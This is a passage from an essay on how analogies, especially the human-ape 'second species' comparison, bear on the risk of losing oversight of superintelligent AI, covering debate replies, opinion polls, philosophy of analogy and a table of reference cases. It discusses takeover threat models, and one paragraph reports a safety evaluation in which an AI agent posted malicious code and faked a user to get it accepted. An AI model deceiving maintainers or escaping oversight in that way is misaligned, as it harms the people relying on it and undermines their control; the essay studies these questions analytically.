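Barnett wants people to replace most analogies with "object-level" arguments, meaning specific claims and detailed models of AI systems themselves. His essay doesn't supply such a model, and he says it isn't meant to. He does describe what he expects, but he calls this a picture, not an argument. He expects companies to deliberately shape AI systems to fill roles like those people fill now, and people to evaluate, inspect and select the systems. He also expects that progress will probably be gradual, and that oversight will increase dramatically as AI's effects grow. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends.

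David Manheim, another commenter, objected to the word "straightforward". He argued that expecting a trend to continue in a straight line is also an intuition, and that Barnett had offered neither a detailed mechanism nor concrete predictions to support it. Because this kind of informal reasoning still depends on metaphor, Manheim considered it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and worse than an open analogy because the comparison is hidden.

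Manheim is right that Barnett's extrapolation depends on an unstated comparison between today's AI systems and later ones. But that comparison could be shown wrong sooner than the one between species. Barnett's view will look less plausible if AI systems become harder to inspect or correct next year, whereas what happened between humans and apes is already settled. But Barnett is describing a period in which AI systems match and begin to slightly exceed human intelligence. He could be right about that period and still have told us little about superintelligence, which is what the species-gap argument is about.

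Other replies defended analogies as useful in conversation. A commenter called RobertM said they help people find disagreements very quickly because they pack a lot of information into a few words. Leong argued that most people need something concrete to hold on to, so if people worried about AI stopped using analogies, they would give up a tool that the other side would keep. He suggested presenting the analogy that fits your view alongside a plausible opposing one, then explaining why yours is better or where between the two you think AI falls.

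Leong thought the Cotra interview had done this fairly well, because Wiblin had also brought up the view of AI as a tool, like a can opener or Google Maps. Barnett disagreed. He said that serious optimists about AI, such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson, don't think of it as Google Maps. A pair of analogies helps only if opponents would choose the second one, and the easiest way to ensure this is to let them choose it.

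Barnett later made a stronger version of his complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), written with two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. They write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables. They note that the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no empirical research. They also object that the book's theory makes no predictions about present systems, so no observation could count against it. They mainly criticise the book's comparison with evolution, but a critic could also demand that the ape comparison make predictions.

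Barnett and colleagues use plenty of analogies themselves. To show that an AI could be partly controllable, they point to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot easily take over the world. This does show that such a middle ground exists. They also compare suspicion of friendly AI systems to suspicion of a coworker whose homemade cookies might in theory be poisoned. Here they make the mistake that Barnett warned about in 2024. We trust the coworker's cookies because we have long experience of coworkers, hardly any of whom poison people. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so the reader's confidence comes from a feature that only the coworker case has.

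### Comparisons in policy

Misleading analogies matter more if they affect law and policy, and Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues that they do. His survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, lists 55 ways people have described AI, from "brain" and "black box" to "weapon" and "slave". Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

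Several of his entries are close to the species-gap argument. Describing AI as an alien draws attention to how incomprehensible and deceptive it might be. Describing it as an animal raises questions about who is liable for what it does and whether it deserves protection from abuse, because in this comparison the AI is the less capable creature. An official who hears that AI is "like another species" could worry about either humanity's safety or the AI's welfare.

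The effect of a metaphor can be modest. Maas cites a 2011 study in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". The first group favoured law-and-order policies more, while the second gave more weight to policies like those used in public health. But a majority in both groups preferred law and order.

Maas says that in a sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. He recommends asking which features it emphasises, which it hides and what other metaphors are available. This is sensible advice for people drafting a law, but it is less adequate for the species-gap argument, because the claim that humans will lose control of superintelligent AI is a prediction, which can be wrong.

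### Polls on AI-risk arguments

In 2024, AI Impacts ran four polls on how the American public responds to arguments of this kind, with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

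In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already fairly high before anyone read an argument, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

The first, much smaller poll had the opposite result: 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts thinks this was because each argument in that poll came with a list of counterarguments. When it removed them in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This is a concern for Leong's idea of opposed pairs, since people might react more to the existence of an objection than to its quality. One reader of the results suggested adding a response to each counterargument, but wondered whether that would reverse the effect again.

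The second species argument ranked below the leading arguments but above the weakest group, which included arguments about AI's large impacts and about systems nobody understands. The argument from expert opinion ranked last.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. A control should do little to raise estimates, and this one was the third worst at raising them, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Perhaps they were rating whether the text was believable, and the claim about music is quite believable. Other answers were harder to explain, such as that of one person who gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

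AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and says that it did no careful analysis or error checking. The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Estimates moved more in both directions when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, and people who chose from buttons started with lower estimates.

The main result is also less certain than it looks. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. It would produce a split at least as uneven as the first poll's only about 1% of the time, but that poll had just 40 participants. The main poll spread 500 people over eleven arguments, so each argument had perhaps 45 readers, of whom about 16 changed their estimates. That is too few to say with confidence that the second species argument persuades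 people more or less than the arguments ranked near it.

A larger poll would have fixed that problem, but it would still have measured persuasion rather than the strength of the evidence. The polls can't settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and Barnett either, because nobody asked participants what they imagined while reading. In a better experiment, researchers would give one group the comparison with gorillas, another a comparison with dogs, and a third the same claim about AI without any animals. They would then ask all three groups whether they expected AI systems to have drives of their own and to act together against people. If the groups gave similar answers, Barnett would have less reason for concern.

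## How far one analogy can move a probability

Polls can measure how much the ape comparison changes people's views, but deciding how much it should requires an account of how a known case supports a conclusion about an unknown one. More similarities do not always mean more support, so the simplest account, which just counts similarities, is wrong.

### Why counting similarities fails

In 1843 John Stuart Mill described an argument from analogy as a competition between the known points of agreement and the known points of difference. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he reasoned, the probability is 0.9 that any further property of one belongs to the other. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod made this more mathematical by treating the known properties like balls drawn at random from an urn.

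The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. Nobody knows how to count properties, so the ratio depends on how someone chooses to list them. The sample also isn't random, because the person making the argument picks the properties. Someone who fears AI can name memory, speed, planning and persuasion as four ways superintelligence would surpass humans as humans surpass apes. A sceptic can merge those into one similarity, "greater ability", and name hunger, ageing, offspring and territory as four differences. The score changes from four similarities and no differences to one similarity and four differences without any new evidence about apes or AI.

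Some similarities count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But cold hinders life, so Mars was a better place for it 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was warmer and less like Antarctica. Similarly, a superintelligence that needed food and sleep would be more like humans, but would probably be easier to control.

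Some philosophers still build formal models around similarity. *Analogical reasoning* (Douven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2025) takes up an approach that Rudolf Carnap left unfinished at his death. But we can't use an overall similarity score to determine whether it matters that humans build AI.

### Bartha's two tests

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, begins with the source case instead. He first asks whether the known similarities are clearly connected to the outcome in the source. He then asks whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which requires that there be no known critical difference between the two cases.

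Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, gives an example from physics. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and around 1870 George Stokes suggested that something in the gas might be vibrating like a string or a tuning fork. The analogy passes the first test because the connection in the source is clear, since a string vibrates at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency. If hydrogen behaved the same way, its frequencies would stand in simple ratios. In 1871 George Stoney found some that fitted, but the ratios involved the numbers 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected frequencies were missing, so the analogy failed the second test.

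According to the species-gap argument, greater intelligence leads to dominance. Making that connection clear requires explaining which abilities gave humans control and how, and there is separate disagreement about whether accumulated culture was responsible. No ape ever oversaw a human, so an argument that humans will lose oversight has to rely on dominance and assume that a party powerful enough to dominate could also escape its overseers.

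Whether the argument passes the second test depends on why humans dominate other species. If they dominate because they can out-plan any opponent, it matters little that people build AI. If they dominate because they wanted land and nobody restrained them while they were still weak, it matters a great deal that people choose an AI's training and can test it early. Nobody has established which explanation is right, so there is no *known* critical difference and the argument passes. But the test is lenient. Passing it shows only that the conclusion deserves investigation, not whether its probability is 5% or 50%.

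### Norton's material theory

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher John Norton argues that no general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, an analogy is good only if some particular fact about the two cases justifies the inference. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain peaks. His inference was good because straight rays of sunlight make shadows on the moon the same way as on Earth, where the rising sun lights the peaks first.

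Norton also lists analogies that seemed strong but failed, such as the one between heat and a fluid. Scientists in the early nineteenth century knew that heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, much as a fluid flows, so it was natural to conclude that heat is a substance whose total quantity never changes. By the middle of the century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other, which means the quantity does change. Requiring a causal connection in the source wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the source had one.

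For the species-gap argument, the general fact that would justify the inference is something like "a large cognitive advantage brings control, whatever its origin". On Norton's theory, we can't infer anything about AI from the apes unless we know this fact, and if we do know it, we can apply it to AI directly. The Encyclopedia objects that the theory is of little help in cases like this one, where the general fact is in doubt. People have to act before they know whether it is true, and they want to know how much to believe in the meantime. But Norton's theory does imply that they should look for evidence about the general fact, not for more ways in which humans resemble superintelligence.

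### Worth investigating, or probable

In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravity inside a hollow shell. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. He used the analogy to pick this law from countless others that fitted what people then knew. The analogy was useful because it gave people a specific law to test, so asking whether it made that law 30% or 60% probable would miss the point.

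Benjamin Franklin reasoned by analogy in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, asked whether lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run the corresponding experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and afterwards might be too late. People are therefore tempted to treat comparisons between species as a substitute for one.

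Some analogies give a conclusion a high probability. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude found that builders can predict a full-sized ship's water resistance from a small model if a number calculated from speed and length is the same for both. Bartha calls this strong support because a well-confirmed law covers both the model and the ship.

He puts some medical research on mice in an intermediate group. In humans, the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy results from faults in one gene, and its severity depends on a second, backup gene. Mice have only the first gene. A mouse with at least one normal copy stays healthy, and a mouse with none dies before birth, so mice never get the disease naturally. Researchers therefore delete one copy and alter the other to imitate the human backup gene. These mice develop the disease, and experiments on them have helped produce treatments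 for people.

The species-gap argument is weak by this standard. It uses one case to suggest that a regularity might cover both animals and machines, rather than starting from an established one. Researchers made the mice informative by giving them the relevant mechanism, but nobody can rerun human evolution with apes in charge of the training. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI system, which doesn't involve comparing species.

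### Old evidence and missing priors

Bayesians represent confidence as a probability, and they count a fact as evidence for a hypothesis if learning it should raise the hypothesis's probability. This is a problem for the ape comparison, because everyone who hears it already knows that humans dominate apes. They can't learn that fact again, so the probability shouldn't change. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

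A new hypothesis poses another problem, because people may have no prior for the evidence to change. A prior is the probability someone gave the hypothesis before learning the evidence, and many people have never given any probability to losing oversight of a superintelligence.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who follows a rule of raising a probability because of a good analogy, without any new evidence, will accept as fair a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

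The Encyclopedia describes three ways of giving analogies a role despite these problems. Wesley Salmon suggested that they help to set priors. An analogy shows that a hypothesis is serious enough to start with more than a negligible probability, which ordinary evidence then revises. This fits the ape comparison fairly well. A person who had never considered losing oversight might reasonably start giving it a probability high enough to worry about. But Salmon's suggestion doesn't determine how high that probability should be.

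More liberal Bayesians let people revise their priors after reflection, without any rule. A person who knew about the gorillas but had never connected them with AI could revise in this way, since noticing a connection between familiar facts can be a real discovery. But without a rule, nobody can say whether a particular revision was too large.

The remaining approach is to collect new evidence from the source case and work out what it implies for the target. Some philosophers also think analogies can do more than set priors. Nappo (2022) argues in *Confirmation by analogy* that they can support untested hypotheses in a Bayesian sense, depending on the context, and finds that they do so largely when they meet Mary Hesse's criteria.

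### The shared-mechanism model

The most detailed version of the third approach comes from research on black holes. Physicists expect black holes to give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the glow's temperature would be about a hundred million times lower than that of the background radiation that fills space. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) likens detecting it to seeing the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

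Physicists study black holes by analogy with fluids that flow faster than sound. Sound can't escape upstream from such a fluid, just as light can't escape from a black hole, and the equations for the two have the same form. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the equivalent of Hawking radiation in an ultracold gas. Does his result make it more probable that black holes radiate?

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, say that an experiment on a gas isn't evidence about black holes just because the same equations describe both. Someone who sees no deeper link between the two should learn nothing about one from the other. The link they propose is the assumption that, in both, physics at extremely high frequencies, which nobody fully understands, has little effect on the radiation. The experiment makes radiation from black holes more probable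 only by making this assumption more probable.

They prove that the probability for the target goes up when four conditions hold:

- people are neither certain that the shared mechanism exists nor certain that it doesn't;
- the mechanism makes the expected outcome in the target more probable;
- the mechanism makes the scientists' account of the source more probable;
- and the observation is evidence for that account of the source.

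If people already have strong independent reasons to believe in the mechanism, the experiment adds little support. Successful repeats in different materials add further support, but each adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. Using one set of plausible numbers, Dardashti and colleagues find that three or four successes bring the total close to that limit.

This model avoids the problem of old evidence because Steinhauer's result was new, whereas the outcome for gorillas is already known. The model can still be useful for apes, because it shows how much of a person's present confidence the comparison with apes could justify.

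### An example with invented numbers

Let M be the statement that a large cognitive advantage brings control, however that advantage arose. Let E be the fact that humans dominate apes, and let H be the outcome that humans lose oversight of superintelligent AI. All the numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real danger.

Someone who doesn't yet know how things turned out between humans and apes might give M a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.8 if M is true and 0.2 if M is false. Their overall probability for H would then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

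They also think that human dominance would have a probability of 0.9 if M were true and 0.5 if it were false. Now they learn that humans do dominate apes:

1. The overall probability of E was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.
2. The new probability of M is 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.643.
3. The new probability of H is 0.643 × 0.8 + 0.357 × 0.2, or about 0.59.

So the apes have raised H by about nine percentage points. In general, the rise is

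[P(M) × P(not M) ÷ P(E)] × [P(E given M) − P(E given not M)] × [P(H given M) − P(H given not M)].

The second bracket measures how much better M predicts what happened to the apes, and the third measures how much M matters for AI. If either is zero, the comparison with apes does not change the probability.

Now suppose the person thinks culture would probably have given humans dominance anyway, so E has a probability of 0.85 even if M is false. E is then almost as likely if M is false as if M is true, so the probability of H rises only to about 0.51.

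| Invented assumptions | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|
| M starts at 0.5; E has probability 0.9 if M is true, 0.5 if not | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but E has probability 0.85 if M is false | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| As in the first row, but M starts at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| M is already certain | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The probability of H can't go above 0.8 in this example, however good the evidence from animals is. Such evidence can at most make M certain, and H would then have a probability of 0.8. The remaining 0.2, which only evidence about AI could reduce, is the chance that humans keep oversight even though large cognitive advantages generally bring control, perhaps because the AI never tries to escape oversight.

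Gorillas, chimpanzees and dolphins count as little more than one observation, because all three cases result from a single event, the rise of humans. Once we know that humans came to dominate gorillas, we can be almost sure that they dominate chimpanzees too, whether or not M is true. If the chance that humans dominate each further animal is 0.99 given M and 0.98 otherwise, chimpanzees and dolphins together raise the probability of H only from 0.586 to 0.589. If the three cases were independent, and each favoured M as strongly as the first, the probability of H would rise to 0.59, then 0.66, then 0.71. A second full observation would have to involve a different species whose intelligence did or didn't bring it control, and which cases of that kind to count is a separate question.

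The example also shows how people can count old evidence twice. Someone who has always known about the apes should already be at 0.59. If they hear the gorilla comparison in a talk and update again, they move to 0.66 without having learned anything.

### Objections to the model

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich 2018) argues that Dardashti and colleagues beg the question. Carrying a result from the gas to the black hole requires assuming that the same kind of theory describes both. Nobody can check this assumption for a black hole, and it is part of what an observation of Hawking radiation was supposed to confirm. No number of experiments on fluids can establish it. Likewise, studying more apes can't show that M applies to a superintelligence.

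In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha makes a related point with coins. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, puts a coin biased towards heads into each of two boxes. If it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails into each box instead. They then take one box away. You toss the coin from the other box and get heads. This is good evidence that the coin you can't see also favours heads, but only because of how the boxes were filled. Bartha argues that the same is true of the black-hole model. The model seems to assume only that the shared mechanism has some chance of being real, but its setup already guarantees that the source and the target are linked.

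In the invented example, the phrase "whatever its origin" provides the guarantee. A narrower statement, that a large cognitive advantage brings control among animals that evolved side by side, predicts human dominance just as well as M does but implies nothing about machines. Suppose M starts at 0.5, the narrower statement alone at 0.25, and the view that intelligence rarely brings control at 0.25, and that the first two each give human dominance a probability of 0.9 and the last gives it 0.1. M and H then end up with the same probabilities as before, with H at 0.59. M is still twice as probable as the narrower statement alone. H rose only because the evidence nearly ruled out the view that intelligence rarely brings control.

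Few people who disagree about AI hold that view. Someone who already rejects it, and is unsure only whether M or the narrower statement is true, would learn nothing from the apes. This seems to me the most serious limit on the comparison, because most sceptics about the danger accept that intelligence is powerful but doubt that the pattern extends to machines that people design.

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, worry that under the model almost any observation could slightly support almost any hypothesis, because everything in the universe shares a cause in the Big Bang. They admit the effect may be too small to matter. They also describe a patient choosing between two drugs. The first cured 80% of the people who took it. The second cured 95% of rats, from which doctors calculate that it should cure 80% of people. Feldbacher-Escamilla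 and Gebharter expect nearly everyone to choose the first drug, although the figure for people is 80% in both cases. Under the model, evidence from the source can even count for more than direct evidence from the target.

They therefore suggest using the source to predict the result of a direct test, then giving the hypothesis only as much support as that uncertain prediction justifies. Suppose a direct test of oversight would go badly with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. With the example's original numbers, their method raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.53 instead of 0.59. Under this method, evidence from the source never counts for more than direct evidence would.

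Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, found that under the original model, an analogy sometimes gives less support when people believe the source and target are more similar. They built an alternative in which support always rises with similarity, and argue that the two models fit different types of analogy. A person's answer can therefore depend on which model they use as well as on their beliefs about apes and AI.

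### When direct evidence makes the analogy redundant

Aristotle gave an early example of reasoning from one case to another. The Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so wars against neighbours are evils. It would therefore be an evil for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes. Someone who already knows that wars against neighbours are evils doesn't need the Phocian example. Likewise, if research on AI showed whether a large cognitive advantage brings control over the people who built the system, the comparison with apes would add no further evidence. In the shared-mechanism model, that comparison bears on H only through M, so it no longer affects the probability of H once M is settled.

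Direct evidence can also reduce the effect of the ape comparison without settling M. With the example's original numbers, human dominance has a probability of 0.82 if H is true and 0.58 if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.59. Suppose long testing of AI systems had already lowered that probability to 0.05, and the tests gave no information about M except through H. The same ratio would raise it only to about 0.07. If the tests had gone badly and raised it to 0.95, the ape comparison would add about one percentage point.

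Tests on existing AI systems are only indirect evidence about full superintelligence, because researchers still have to extrapolate from weaker systems to much stronger ones. Crowther and colleagues' objection applies to that step too. But existing AI systems are machines that people designed, trained and tried to oversee, so testing them can help distinguish M from the narrower statement about animals. The tests can also produce surprising results, whereas what happened to the gorillas is already known.

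## Which comparison cases to count

Humans and apes are one case of a less capable party dealing with a more capable one. People who argue about AI have proposed many others, and in some of them the less capable party did rather well. Anyone estimating how often that happens has to decide which cases to include, and that choice can change the estimate a lot.

### Reference class forecasting and the evidence for it

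Forecasters who take the outside view start from how often something happened in a reference class of similar cases, then adjust cautiously for anything unusual about the new case.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews the evidence that this helps. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament with hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team gave a randomly chosen group of its volunteers less than an hour of training in comparison classes and several other techniques. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between forecasts and what happened, were 6 to 11% better than those of the untrained group. When trained forecasters noted which techniques they had used, only the use of comparison classes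 was associated with significantly greater accuracy, though Kokotajlo wondered whether questions with an obvious comparison class are simply easier.

Most of the questions concerned geopolitics less than a year ahead. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. So the evidence is good for ordinary questions but weak for questions about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

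### One event, many classes

The reference class problem arises when a case belongs to several groups with different odds. For example, a fifty-year-old woman might smoke, run marathons and have two parents over ninety. Smokers, marathon runners and children of long-lived parents have different chances of reaching eighty. If we narrow the group until it fits her exactly, she is its only member, and there is no record to consult.

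Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main accounts face it as well, including those that define probability as degree of belief. The versions that avoid it do so by being so uninformative that they can't explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The woman has one chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no single chance independent of such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek accepts that she still has to decide which to use when she buys a pension.

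*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make a great many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but can't solve it for an individual case. The question of whether people will keep oversight of superintelligence is one such case.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he recommended that people stop using the term. He had heard it applied to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for one's own biases, and distrusting claims that sound weird, among other things. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The tournaments had given reference classes a good reputation, and people were extending it to methods that the tournaments hadn't supported.

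Analogy is one of those methods. Kokotajlo says it is like a reference class but with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weaker. He doesn't object to analogies if people call them that. On his account, someone who presents the gorilla comparison as "the outside view" is claiming experimental support for an untested method.

One commenter replied that forecasters handle rival classes routinely. Every question in the tournaments belonged to many possible classes, with no clear principle for choosing the right one, and the best forecasters still did well. The commenter also thought that people trust their own step-by-step arguments too much. Some had argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing. But the roboticist Hans Moravec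 judged in 1990 that machines had recently reached insect level, and Nick Bostrom in 1998 dated the same milestone to the 1970s. A class of similar past judgments would have given people reason to doubt the argument.

This is a good reply about forecasting tournaments. Forecasters received scores on hundreds of questions, so they could learn which reference classes worked, and the best forecasters often averaged several. Nobody has received a score on any question about superintelligence, so nobody has been able to learn in this way which classes work for it.

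Later reviewers of the essay objected to the ban itself. One pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving those words up. This reviewer gave the milder advice to ask people what they mean by the term, which Kokotajlo called very sensible, though he stood by the ban. Another reviewer kept using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms.

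### Babies, parasites and farm animals

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, proposed the best-known alternative to the gorilla comparison. In a conference talk reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate it. He repeated the claim in an interview with Zhao (2025).

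A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't check whether she is giving it the right medicine or correct her if she isn't. She makes nearly all the decisions, and the baby does well because she wants it to. The case is evidence that a weaker party can flourish under a stronger one that cares about it, which is what Hinton hopes for, but it is hardly evidence about oversight. Mothers care because natural selection favoured those whose babies survived, and developers would have to produce that concern in an AI some other way.

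*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hinton said there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. He compared human oversight to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Hinton's remark covers only the number of successes. Their scarcity would be stronger evidence if less intelligent creatures had often tried to control more intelligent ones, but hardly any animal has been in a position to try.

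Parasites are an exception he could have mentioned. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled organism that reproduces in cats. Rodents that carry it lose their innate fear of cats, one of several such cases in McGill (2025), *External Intelligences and Parasitic Pathways*. The parasite has no brain, and it benefits when a cat eats its host. But it steers only one part of the rodent's behaviour, by a method that natural selection arrived at through an enormous number of failures. People overseeing a superintelligence would have to succeed with far fewer. The same goes for the beetle larvae that eat frogs, which *Hunting Superintelligence*, by The Fight to Spread Life, presents as a case of a less intelligent animal beating a more intelligent one.

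Domesticated animals, including golden retrievers, belong in the opposite category. Humans select which traits to keep in both animals and AI, but they were the stronger party when they bred animals and would be the weaker one with superintelligent AI.

### Companies, hired experts and countries

A large company can do things that no individual could, and its interests often conflict with the public's. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* objects that the usual argument for catastrophe from AI would also apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed the world. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies have depended on employees who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, while a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

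Economists have studied a case closer to oversight, the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) who knows things the principal doesn't and may want different things. The agent can then collect an "agency rent", the extra gains that come from the principal not seeing everything the agent knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson used this research against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Hanson wrote that economists typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

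Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked whether the research supports him. They searched extensively and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the two are equally rational or the principal is more rational. We can't infer from modest rents between well-matched parties what happens when the parties are badly mismatched.

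Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years, until they had more influence than people. Economic models measure how much an agent gains, but not what it later does with the money.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too*. He wrote that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument assumes that institutions could catch and punish a powerful AI. Hanson answered his critics that people can complain about any theory's assumptions, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show it. His reply is a reasonable warning against ignoring economics, but the dispute is about a large gap in ability, which the models almost never include.

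A few historical cases test Hanson's comparison to a young monarch. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and his uncle, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months. Louis XIV of France became king at four, with his mother as regent, and went on to rule for decades. His case also resembles Hinton's example of a mother and baby. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying a related group, rulers whose own guards killed them.

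Other researchers borrow the economists' concepts without claiming a track record. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI its goals with writing a contract that can't cover every situation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. This work could help people design oversight, but it adds no cases to the count.

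Relations between countries provide many cases. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which collects historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, concludes that the stronger party often dictates the future. Spain's conquest of the Aztec Empire fits that conclusion, but Uruguay has governed itself between Brazil and Argentina for most of two centuries. In both examples, the sides were equally intelligent but differed in weapons, wealth or numbers.

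Finally, people already direct software that outperforms them. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, and its owner can close it at any time. More general systems have been harder to manage. Field relays Christiano's account of a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. Control of software may also be temporary. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* suggests that human drivers may become rare once software drives better, and that software could take over other decisions in the same way.

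### Ten cases

The table below compares these cases. Several entries are debatable, and "kept control" means different things in different rows. For apes it means having a say over their own future, while for chess players it means being able to close a program.

| Weaker and stronger party | Gap in general ability | Conflict of interest | Did the weaker make or select the stronger? | Did the weaker keep control? |
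|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes and humans | Large | Severe | No | No |
| Farm animals and farmers | Large | Severe | No | No |
| Aztecs and Spain | None; large in weapons | Severe | No | No |
| *Toxoplasma* and rodents | Large | Severe | No | Yes, over one behaviour |
| Uruguay and its neighbours | None; large in size | Moderate | No | Yes |
| The public and corporations | Disputed | Moderate | Yes | Mostly |
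| Clients and hired experts | Small | Moderate | Yes | Mostly |
| Chess players and chess programs | None; large at chess | None | Yes | Yes |
| Babies and mothers | Large but temporary | Slight | No | Mixed |
| Child monarchs and regents | Moderate but temporary | Often severe | Rarely | Mixed |

Laplace's rule of succession turns a count like this into a probability. It starts with every rate of loss from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *k* losses in *n* cases, the probability of a rate *p* is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average of *p* is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the estimated probability of a loss in the next case. Counting only the apes gives one loss in one case, for an estimate of 2/3, or 0.67. Counting all eight cases with a fairly clear outcome gives three losses, for an estimate of 4/10, or 0.40.

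Other rules for admitting cases give other answers:

| Which cases to admit | Cases | Losses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes and humans only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| All cases with a fairly clear outcome | 8 | 3 | 0.40 |
| All ten, with mixed outcomes as losses | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Clear outcome and severe conflict | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Clear outcome and a large general gap | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| The weaker party made or selected the stronger | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
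| A large general gap, and the weaker party made or selected the stronger | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

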